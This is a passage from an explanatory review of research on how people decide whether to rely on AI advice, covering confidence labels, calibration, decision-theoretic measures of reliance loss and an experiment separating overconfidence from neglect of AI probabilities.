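These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. In the original analysis, the odds that a person would leave a question to the AI rose by about 21% for each 10-point rise in their estimate of its accuracy and fell by about 14% for each 10-point rise in their self-confidence.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI mattered more than self-confidence, but the evidence for a difference is weak. On the log-odds scale, the effect was 1.92 for beliefs about the AI (standard error 0.32) and −1.54 for self-confidence (standard error 0.34), so the gap in size is about as large as the uncertainty in either effect. People who compare the AI's accuracy with their own would also be expected to give the two nearly equal weight.

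If people were trying to choose whichever source they thought more accurate, they did so inconsistently. Someone who was 70% confident in their own answers and always followed this rule would never use an AI they thought was 50% accurate and would always use one they thought was 90% accurate. In the experiment, the same change in belief only about doubled the odds of using the AI. Some people may have preferred to do the task themselves, or may have judged that a particular question was easier or harder than the rest.

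### Does it matter that the source is an AI?

People might read an AI's record differently from a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people and excluded the fastest and slowest from the analysis, leaving 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and after each sequence decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but one group believed they were an AI's predictions of share prices, another a person's predictions, and a third dice rolls.

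The researchers paired each mostly successful sequence with its mirror image, with successes and failures swapped. People counted on a success more often after the mostly successful sequences than after their mirror images, by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human forecaster and 30 for the dice.

Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", between a person and a random device. The difference between AI and dice is clear, but the difference between AI and a human is doubtful. A test comparing participants' average reactions found no significant difference. A regression on all the individual decisions did find one, but it didn't account for some people reacting more strongly to past success than others. Leaving out that variation makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

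The results for streaks were similar. People who thought they were seeing dice were less likely to expect another success when the successes came late in the sequence than when they came early, as if a failure were due. People who thought they were seeing an AI or a human barely reacted to the order on average, with no detectable difference between the two groups.

The researchers didn't examine whether any of these reactions were correct, but the rules for the dice allow a rough check. Participants knew that each sequence came from rolls against a fixed, hidden threshold. If all six thresholds were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would imply about a 70% chance of another. People should therefore have counted on a success after every mostly successful sequence and after none of the others, a difference of 100 points rather than the 30 observed. Share prices, however, are so hard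 to predict that six correct predictions out of eight are weak evidence of skill. People reacted more to the AI's record than to the dice record, although the dice record was probably more informative.

### Reading a declared accuracy

A developer can tell users how accurate an AI is instead of leaving them to work it out. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but that the effect depended on the accuracy they observed in use.

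People may also misread the figure itself. In 2012 Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney showed that a straight line on the log-odds scale describes how people distort probabilities in many tasks:

$$\text{log-odds}(\text{perceived}) = \gamma\,\text{log-odds}(\text{declared}) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{log-odds}(p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the one probability that a person perceives without distortion, and $\gamma$ is how strongly their perception responds to changes in the declared probability. Perceived probabilities shift towards $p_0$ when $\gamma$ is below 1 and away from it when $\gamma$ is above 1.

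If $\gamma$ were 0.6 and $p_0$ were 50%, for example, a declared accuracy of 95% would feel like 85%, and one of 60% would feel like 56%. Someone who is right 90% of the time would then wrongly prefer their own answers to an AI's that are right 95% of the time. Zhang and Maloney found that the distortion varied across tasks such as choosing between gambles and estimating frequencies, so its size for an AI's declared accuracy is uncertain. Responding too weakly to an AI's stated probability, whatever the cause, is called *AI neglect*, and Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found it in radiologists.

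### Reading the confidence attached to an answer

A confidence label on each answer could be more useful than a single overall figure if the label is informative. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when the label is often uninformative. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

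Fregosi and colleagues call an AI's answer "calibrated" if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 answers, eight were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and five had medium confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the answer was calibrated and by 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

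The experiment measures how much more people gain from trusting an AI's confidence label when the label is right than when it is wrong. It doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, which can't apply to a single answer. It also doesn't compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one, because every participant saw a mix of correctly and incorrectly labelled answers from the same AI.

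The researchers' two measures of bias show how strongly people responded to the labels. The first covers cases where the AI was right and the person started out wrong. It is the ratio of times people stayed wrong to times they switched to the right answer. The second covers cases where the AI was wrong and the person started out right. It is the ratio of times people ended up wrong to times they stayed right. A ratio of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common, and lower is better.

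| AI's stated confidence | Resisting right advice | Giving in to wrong advice | Usefulness rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 | 2.24 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 | 1.87 |

When the AI was right but its answer was labeled low-confidence, people who started out wrong mostly kept their wrong answer. When it was wrong but labeled high-confidence, people who started out right usually kept their answer, though they switched to the AI's more often than with the other labels. Usefulness ratings also varied with the label. High-confidence answers scored 0.61 points above low-confidence ones, while calibrated answers scored only 0.12 above miscalibrated ones.

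People put this much weight on confidence labels that were almost uninformative. Of the 15 answers labeled high or low confidence, the label was accurate for eight (high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one) and misleading for seven. *Learning to Trust* examined whether people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their exact size. Everyone saw the same advice and the same confidence label for a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the results. For instance, wrong advice labeled medium confidence misled people less often than wrong advice labeled low confidence, which is hard to explain by the labels alone.

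### How far the results carry over

In all of these experiments, people adjusted their trust in the direction the evidence suggested. They trusted an AI more when it said it was sure, when its label read "high" and when it had just been right. But Fregosi and colleagues found that people relied heavily on labels that were almost uninformative, and Biswas and colleagues found that people made too little use of very informative feedback. This may be because a label appears right beside the answer, whereas people have to remember and tally the AI's past results themselves.

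Most participants were ordinary adults answering questions outside their own field that many of them couldn't answer alone. Experts can check an AI's reasoning against what they know, and may be much better at spotting wrong answers than the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. But experts don't always use an AI's probabilities well, as the radiologists' neglect of them shows.

The AIs in these experiments were also wrong far more often than current models are on similar questions. Only the AI in the picture task was right 90% of the time. People have fewer chances to learn what an AI gets wrong when it makes few errors. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a person has an 82% chance of seeing no errors in the first ten answers and a 36% chance of seeing none in the first fifty. Someone who has seen no errors might estimate the AI's overall accuracy quite well without knowing what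 its mistakes look like.

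## How is the loss from choosing the wrong answer measured?

A mistaken belief about an AI's accuracy or one's own does harm only if it leads to the wrong choice. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time should follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, and will still follow it if they believe it is right 95% of the time. To measure the harm, researchers have to look at what people choose when they and the AI disagree, and work out which choices were mistakes.

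### Counting accepted and rejected advice

Studies usually measure this loss by how often people accept wrong advice (*over-reliance*) and reject right advice (*under-reliance*). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines both for cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Over-reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and under-reliance is how often they didn't switch when it was right. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

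Some researchers also count cases as over-reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI has over-relied on it. The radiologist and AI from the first section make independent errors and are both wrong in 6 of 100 cases. The radiologist would count as over-relying in those 6 cases even without ever looking at the AI's answers.

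Restricting the count to disagreements fixes this, but a choice still counts as right or wrong depending on how it turned out, which is a deeper problem. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance. In one of its examples, an AI approves two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Accepting the AI's advice then counts as right the first time and wrong the second, even though the applications were identical. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which relying on the AI is appropriate if it was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person could know at the time.

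Even a person with perfect judgment about when to follow an AI will sometimes accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). Suppose the person and the AI disagree on four yes-or-no questions, and the AI's chances of being right are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The person does best by following the AI on the first two and keeping their own answer on the others. On average, the AI will be right on 2.2 of the four questions and wrong on 1.8. The person will accept wrong advice 0.4 times (0.1 + 0.3) and reject right advice 0.6 times (0.4 + 0.2). Chance alone therefore produces 22% over-reliance (0.4/1.8) and 27% under-reliance (0.6/2.2).

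The counts can also be misleading. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed a contradiction in earlier studies. People with AI advice in those studies did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, yet the researchers concluded that the main problem was accepting wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and a person follows it in 85 of them, picked at random. On average, the person accepts wrong advice 17 times and rejects right advice 12 times, so over-reliance looks like the bigger problem. But the person gets 71 right, and would have got 80 right by following the AI every time.

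The counts also don't reflect how much was at stake in each choice. Following an AI with a 49% chance of being right is nearly harmless, while following one with a 5% chance is a serious mistake, but both count as one case of over-reliance if the AI turns out to be wrong.

### Dividing the loss in two

Guo and colleagues instead compare a person's score with the scores that ideal decision-makers would get from the same information. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and chooses between the two. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's:

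$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{the two answers differ})$$

The framework then needs four scores. Suppose the person in the four-question example follows the AI on the first, second and fourth questions, which makes their reliance level 75%. The table gives the chance of a right answer on each question.

| Policy | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
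| Always follow the AI (rational baseline) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Best choice on every question (rational benchmark, $R$) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Best choices that follow the AI three times ($R^m$) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| The person's actual choices ($B$) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The *rational baseline* is the expected score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. Here following the AI is better, since always keeping one's own answer would score 0.45. The *rational benchmark* $R$ is the best expected score from choosing case by case. The difference, $\Delta = R - \text{baseline} = 0.20$, is the most anyone could gain over the baseline by choosing case by case.

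The score $R^m$ belongs to an imaginary decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as the person does, but in the best possible cases. This score divides the person's shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} = \frac{0.75 - 0.70}{0.20} = 0.25$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta} = \frac{0.70 - 0.60}{0.20} = 0.50$$

The person loses a quarter of the possible gain by following the AI too often and half of it by following the AI in the wrong cases. They keep the remaining quarter, which is the 0.05 they score above the baseline. By the standard counts, the same person would have 67% over-reliance and 18% under-reliance, which would make it seem that they mainly need to be more sceptical of the AI.

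Both losses come from this person's one mistake, following the AI on the fourth question, and correcting it would remove the entire loss. The framework splits that loss in two. Following the AI a third time lowers the score by at least 0.05, the reduction if they had done so on the third question. Doing so on the fourth question instead lowers it by another 0.10. Guo and colleagues accept that, in practice, whatever reduces one loss will probably affect the other. If the person became more sceptical and stopped following the AI on the first question instead of the fourth, their reliance level would be ideal, but their score would fall to 0.40.

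Because the framework uses scores, it can penalize some mistakes more than others, such as a missed cancer more than an unnecessary recall. Differences in reliance count only if they change the score. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gets the same score, so there is no loss to divide.

### Estimating what the best decision-maker could know

In a real experiment, researchers see only whether the AI was right on a particular question. They have to estimate its chance of being right, such as 0.7, from the data. Guo and colleagues propose an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark.

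The upper estimate is calculated as if the experiment's data described the world completely. If every case is different, as with hotel reviews or criminal records, each combination of case, human answer and AI answer may appear only once. The imaginary decision-maker then knows whether the AI was right in that one instance and can choose accordingly. The benchmark becomes the share of cases in which at least one of the two answers was right, as if a person could have foreseen chance outcomes.

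This can reverse the conclusion. The radiologist in the first section is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. They disagree in 38 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those. Suppose nothing about a case indicates which of them is right, and the radiologist follows the AI in 24 of the 38 disagreements, chosen at random. The table shows scores and losses in right answers per 100 cases.

| | True values | Upper estimate |
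|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark, $R$ | 80 | 94 |
| Best score at this reliance level, $R^m$ | 76.3 | 94 |
| Radiologist's score, $B$ | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Loss from following the AI too often or too rarely | 3.7 | 0 |
| Loss from following it in the wrong cases | 0 | 17.7 |

The radiologist should have followed the AI every time, but the upper estimate attributes the entire loss to their failure to tell apart cases that nobody could have told apart.

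Dividing by $\Delta$ also causes a problem in this example. The true benchmark equals the baseline of 80, so $\Delta$ is zero and the ratios are undefined. If $\Delta$ were half a point, the true loss of 3.7 points would become a reliance loss of 7.4, or 740% of the possible gain, and a small error in estimating $\Delta$ would change that figure greatly. When $\Delta$ is small, the losses are easier to interpret in points than as ratios.

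For the lower estimate, Guo and colleagues sort similar cases into a limited number of groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. The imaginary decision-maker knows only a case's group and how often the AI and the person are right in that group. A decision-maker with full information could always ignore the other details and do the same, so this score can't exceed the true benchmark if the groups are large enough for their averages to be reliable. To check this, the researchers form the groups on one part of the data and test them on the rest. More groups bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but also widen the gap between the two parts of the data, which is a sign of fitting noise.

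That check may not catch everything. Guo and colleagues describe splitting the data at random. If they split it by individual decision, different participants' answers to the same review or exam question would appear in both parts. The imaginary decision-maker could then learn the answer to a question from one part and use it in the other, which no participant could do. Splitting the data by question would prevent this.

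In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers later developed a related method that trains a statistical model to predict the truth from the available information. They recommend cross-validating the model and compare the results from three kinds of model. They also show how to compare AI systems when nobody knows exactly how serious each mistake is. In one application, they use data on people detecting deepfake videos to measure how much each source of information could raise an ideal decision-maker's score, as a share of the increase possible with all the information combined. The share was about 65% for the AI's predictions, about 15% for people's unaided judgments, and only about 30% for the judgments people made after seeing the AI's predictions, so people lost more than half of the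 useful information that the AI gave them.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues (2024) applied their framework to three earlier experiments, first with the upper estimate and then with the lower one. They graph the sizes of the losses, so the findings here are comparisons rather than exact figures.

In the first experiment, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with different kinds of help from an AI. People working alone were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The reanalysis found that participants who saw the AI's answers did worse than the AI alone in almost every condition, and that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers,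 so people and the AI together had almost no room to do better than the AI alone.

One group of participants was told the AI's accuracy, and another saw a heatmap of the words behind the AI's answer. Both groups had similar reliance losses, but the group told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people recognise when the AI was the better guide. This is puzzling because the figure was the same for every review, so it couldn't help people tell one review from another. With $\Delta$ this small, the difference between the groups may not mean much.

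The second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), used an AI about as accurate as the participants, which left more room for improvement from working together. Participants with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore suspected that people were relying on the AI too much.

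Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of this experiment that used four-option questions from the US law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than the benchmark would have, but this caused very little loss, since $R^m$ was close to $R$. The main loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases. Participants captured only a small part of the possible gain, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss.

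The upper estimate tends to produce this pattern, as the radiologist example shows, so it matters that the lower estimate gave the same result. The question format may also help explain why following the AI too often caused so little loss. With four options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and then the person loses nothing by following the AI.

Book reviews from the same study offer some support. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed how participants and the AI classified them as positive or negative. People alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Participants were about equally ready to accept and to reject the AI's advice, and Berger and colleagues calculate that changing this balance would have helped less than telling right advice from wrong.

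In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether offenders would be rearrested. Some participants made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's, and others saw the algorithm's prediction from the start. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

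This is the least secure of the three reanalyses. People who saw the algorithm's prediction from the start never gave an answer of their own, so their reliance level has to be calculated another way, which may explain the difference between the groups. Guo and colleagues' summary of their repeat analysis is also ambiguous about which group had the lower reliance loss.

They also conclude that participants were better at giving a probability of rearrest than at predicting yes or no. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, which is 1 minus the squared error for both kinds of answer. Someone who correctly believes the chance of rearrest is 60% scores 0.76 on average by saying "60%" and 0.60 by saying "yes". Better evidence for their conclusion is that the participants' probabilities, but not their yes-or-no answers, scored higher than those of people without the algorithm.

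### What an experiment has to record

The framework requires the answer the person gave before seeing the AI's. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the person's and the AI's answers must be independent and that the cases must be representative. If an experiment deliberately includes many of an AI's mistakes, its baseline and benchmark apply to that selection of cases, not to ordinary use.

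In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants gave a first answer of their own in at least one experiment. But Berger and colleagues, who used data from all three of the reanalysed studies, list only the rearrest experiment among those in which the same people judged the same cases both with and without advice. For the others, the "human answer" has to come from somebody else who worked alone. If a participant would have given the AI's answer anyway but the other person gave a different one, the participant appears to have followed the AI when they had only agreed with it. This makes both losses harder to measure accurately, so the result for the law school questions needs confirming with participants' own first answers.

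Asking for a first answer may change what people do, since they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's first answer or the AI's. It doesn't suit a doctor who moves a dose halfway towards the AI's suggestion, or someone who sees the AI's answer and thinks of a third.

Even with good data, the framework shows only which kind of loss occurred, and leaves open whether people misjudged themselves or the AI.

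### Comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice

Signal detection theory offers a similar division without a benchmark. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends it because two AI systems can lead people to the same accuracy while changing how much evidence they require before accepting an answer. Berger and colleagues use it to study how people take advice. They start from the *hit rate*, the share of right advice that people adopt when they disagree with it, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of wrong advice that they adopt. Then

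$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive $c$ means that they tend to reject advice, and a negative $c$ that they tend to accept it.

Across ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to fake news headlines, people adopted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. These averages give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so people distinguished poorly between right and wrong advice and were too reluctant to accept advice. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, but people followed it in only about 29%. Their final answers were right in about 52% of disagreements, ten percentage points less than if they had always followed the AI.

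These rates average out luck over many decisions, but they don't show how well anyone could have done. In the four-question example, even the perfect decision-maker has a hit rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 22%, for a $d'$ of 1.37. Judging whether a $d'$ of 0.43 is poor requires a benchmark that shows how high $d'$ could have been with the available information.

### The human correction condition

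Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define two simpler conditions. People meet the *human correction* condition if the AI is wrong more often than right when they overrule it. They meet the *algorithmic correction* condition if their own answer was wrong more often than right when they give it up for the AI's.

On yes-or-no questions, if people never abandon an answer that they share with the AI, then

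$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{AI's accuracy} = \Pr(\text{overrule wrong AI}) - \Pr(\text{overrule right AI})$$

People are therefore more accurate than the AI alone exactly when they meet the human correction condition. Likewise, they are more accurate than they would have been without the AI exactly when they meet the algorithmic correction condition. Both conditions follow directly from the definition of being more accurate than the AI or than oneself, so they describe success more than they explain it. But researchers can check them by counting, without estimating what an ideal decision-maker would know.

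Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. All seven met the algorithmic correction condition, but only three met the human correction condition. In those three, the final decisions were more accurate than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts of disagreements.

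| Task | AI right | Clinicians followed the AI | Overruled AI when it was right | Overruled AI when it was wrong | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 56% | 13% | 84% | 91% | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 68% | 32% | 59% | 86% | No |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 68% | 30% | 63% | 85% | No |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 57% | 26% | 66% | 85% | No |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 45% | 27% | 66% | 78% | Yes |
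| Spinal X-rays | 48% | 44% | 19% | 90% | Yes |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 42% | 53% | 23% | 64% | Yes |

In every dataset, clinicians overruled the AI at a higher rate when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell its mistakes from its correct answers even where they failed the condition. The condition compares numbers of cases, not rates, so it also depends on how often the AI is right. The radiologists reading knee scans overruled the AI 202 times when it was wrong and 238 times when it was right. They failed the condition because, when they disagreed with the AI, it was right more often than wrong and they overruled it nearly every time.

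Guo and colleagues' framework can also be applied to the knee data, but only with the upper estimate and with all the radiologists pooled. The AI was right in 284 of the 507 disagreements. A decision-maker with perfect foresight would have got all 507 right. One who followed the AI only 67 times, as the radiologists did, could have got at most 290 right, and the radiologists got 248. Of the 259 right answers they missed, 217 came from following the AI too rarely and 42 from following it in the wrong cases. By the same calculation, following the AI too rarely accounts for more of the loss in all four datasets that failed the condition, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for more in the three that met it. A realistic benchmark could change these splits, since perfect foresight is impossible.

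In the four datasets that failed the condition, clinicians overruled the AI in at least two thirds of disagreements, although it was right in more than half of them. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. This suggests a different explanation from that of Campagner and colleagues, who interpret the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was also simulated in all four datasets, so its accuracy, and therefore the chance of meeting the condition, depended partly on how the researchers had designed it.

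## Does the loss come from misjudging oneself or from misjudging the AI?

Someone who overrules an AI too often may be overrating their own answers or underrating the AI's. The difference matters for training, since teaching people about the AI won't help much if they mainly misjudge themselves. But their choices alone don't show which mistake they made, because both can lead to the same choices.

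### What each error does

The comparison rule for yes-or-no questions and independent errors shows what each mistake does. Write $L(a)$ for the AI's true log-odds of being right and $L(p)$ for the person's. Suppose the person perceives the AI's as $k_a L(a) + c_a$ and their own as $k_p L(p) + c_p$. They then follow the AI when

$$k_a L(a) - k_p L(p) > c_p - c_a$$

For an accurate judge, both multipliers $k$ are 1 and both constants $c$ are 0, so the threshold for the AI's lead, $L(a) - L(p)$, is zero.

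The constants only change how big a lead the AI needs before a person follows it. A person who always feels somewhat too sure needs a bigger lead, so they follow the AI too rarely, but they still follow it in the cases where its lead is biggest. All of their loss is therefore reliance loss. The multipliers can also cause discrimination loss, because they can change which cases look best for following the AI.

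The table shows both errors in two kinds of case.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Person's chance of being right | 60% | 90% |
| AI's chance of being right | 70% | 95% |
| AI's chance of being right if they disagree | 61% | 68% |
| Self-confidence if the person doubles their own odds | 75% | 94.7% |
| Self-confidence if they multiply their own log-odds by 1.6 | 66% | 97% |

Suppose a person faces equally many disagreements of each kind. The best policy is to follow the AI in both, which gives the right answer 64.4% of the time. A person who believes their odds of being right are double what they are, which adds a constant 0.69 to their log-odds, feels surer than the AI in case A but not quite in case B. They therefore follow the AI only in B and are right 53.5% of the time. No one could do better by following the AI in half of these disagreements, so the whole loss of 10.9 points is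 reliance loss.

A person who multiplies their log-odds by 1.6 also follows the AI half the time, but they follow it in A and overrule it in B, where the AI has the larger advantage. They are right only 46.5% of the time. They lose the same 10.9 points from following the AI too rarely, plus 7.0 points of discrimination loss from following it in A rather than B.

This second person's confidence still ranks their own answers correctly, so its resolution, measured by AUC, is unchanged. Their confidence misleads them only when they compare it with the AI's. Bad calibration can therefore make people follow the AI in the wrong cases even if they know which of their own answers are weaker.

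Stretching has this effect only when both probabilities vary. If the person had a 70% chance of being right on every question, multiplying their log-odds by 1.6 would raise their self-confidence to about 80% every time. This constant shift would cause only reliance loss.

Random error also reorders cases, even if it averages to zero. Suppose the person's estimate of their own log-odds is 0.8 too high half the time and 0.8 too low the other half. They then follow the AI in half of the A cases and half of the B cases, and are right 50% of the time. They lose 14.4 points, of which 10.9 are reliance loss and 3.5 are discrimination loss.

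Each of these errors in judging oneself has a matching error in judging the AI. Doubling one's own odds leads to the same choices as halving the AI's, and so does multiplying one's own log-odds by 1.6 compared with dividing the AI's by 1.6. Someone who distorts both in the same way makes no wrong choices. To tell whether people misjudge themselves or the AI, researchers need to know how sure people are as well as what they choose.

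The derivation also applies to Bennouna and colleagues' model of people who combine their own evidence with an AI's. Trust multiplies the AI's log-odds in that model, so low trust can cause both reliance loss and discrimination loss. Bennouna and colleagues, however, connect low trust to reliance loss, and ignorance of overlapping evidence to discrimination loss.

### An experiment on fact-checking

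Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated misjudging oneself from misjudging the AI with an experiment in which ordinary Americans fact-checked statements. The statements came from a public database that annotators built from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants gave the probability that each statement was true. They could look things up, and the screen linked to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

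The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities, told participants this, and checked that they had understood. After each statement, participants saw the AI's assessment, their own and the correct answer.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's assessment. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%. The averages were similar, but whether people or the AI did better depended on the probability the AI gave. When it was near 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly knew or found information that the AI lacked. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy the AI.

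People therefore responded too weakly to the AI when it was confident. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether they overrated their own evidence or underrated the AI's, since either mistake would produce this pattern.

People's probability estimates suggest overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. But they gave these estimates after seeing the AI's assessment, so the errors could come from how they used the AI as well as from how they judged their own evidence.

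### Separating overconfidence from AI neglect

The second stage made it possible to separate misjudging oneself from misjudging the AI. Two thousand people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. They were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's assessment of every statement, and 68.9% of the time when they learned only that about 65% of the statements were true.

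Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky first used the answers people gave without the AI to estimate how much confidence their own evidence justified. In a hypothetical example, if people give each statement in a group a 90% chance of being true, but only 75% of the statements are true, their evidence justifies 75% confidence.

The researchers then estimated how people combined that evidence with the AI's. They could not observe the evidence behind a probability someone gave after seeing the AI's assessment, so they matched evidence to answers by rank. They assumed that, among statements to which the AI gave the same probability, stronger evidence for "true" always led to a higher answer, so the answer at the 80th percentile corresponds to the evidence at the 80th percentile. This gives an estimate of the probability people report for every combination of their own evidence and the AI's assessment.

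The researchers compared these estimates with what a correct use of the same evidence would give. People are overconfident if their answers move too much when their own evidence changes, and they show AI neglect if their answers move too little when the AI's assessment changes. The participants' answers moved far too much with their own evidence and only slightly too little with the AI's assessment.

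Finally, the researchers calculated how much more accurate people would be without these mistakes. Correcting overconfidence alone would add 1.7 percentage points, and correcting AI neglect alone would add 0.1. Correcting everything would add 2.2 points, so 0.4 points of that gain would come only from correcting the mistakes together.

The gap between 1.7 and 0.1 is easier to understand from a simpler version of the analysis, which gives each source a single weight on the log-odds scale:

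$$\text{log-odds(answer)} = b \times \text{log-odds(AI)} + c \times \text{log-odds(own evidence)}$$

If the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. The fact-checkers' weight on the AI, $b$, was 0.8, and their weight on their own evidence, $c$, was 1.6. If we ignore that most statements were true, someone whose own evidence makes them 70% likely to be right should switch to the AI's answer once its confidence exceeds 70%. With the fact-checkers' weights, they switch only when it exceeds 84%. Correcting only the weight on the AI lowers this threshold to 80%, while correcting only the weight on their own evidence lowers it to 74%.

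Even the full 2.2 points is small compared with the roughly 27% of statements that people got wrong with the AI's help. Using a method that needs fewer assumptions, the researchers estimate that at least 7.7% of those wrong answers came from combining evidence badly. Most of the others probably happened because neither the person nor the AI knew enough, though some may reflect errors in the database.

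People also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. Seeing the AI's assessment lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by only 0.1 points on average, but by 2.7 points on the fairly rare statements that the AI rated as probably false.

### How secure the split is

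The researchers registered the two-stage experiment in advance, but not this analysis of overconfidence and AI neglect. It also depends on several assumptions:

- A single number can summarise a person's own evidence about a statement.
- Seeing the AI's assessment changes that evidence only through effort, which the researchers measured by time spent, clicks on the search link and whether people said they had used outside sources.
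- People who put in the same effort have equally good evidence on average.
- Everyone combines their evidence with the AI's in the same way.

The second assumption would fail if people who saw a confident AI searched just as long but looked mainly for facts that agreed with it. The fourth is certainly false in detail, since some people must trust the AI more than others. The resulting split describes an average rule that few individuals may follow.

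Random error in people's answers can also make them look overconfident even if their underlying beliefs are accurate, as Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994. If someone who believes 80% carelessly moves the slider to 95%, their answer makes the group of very confident answers less accurate. Such error could explain part of the fact-checkers' weight of 1.6 on their own evidence. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because people who called a statement certainly false were wrong so often, and the miscalibration was worst among people who hadn't looked anything up.

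The comparison rule's most important assumption is that the person's and the AI's errors are independent, and it holds fairly well here. The correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. A correct rule that accounted for this correlation was very close to one that ignored it.

### Radiologists made a different mistake

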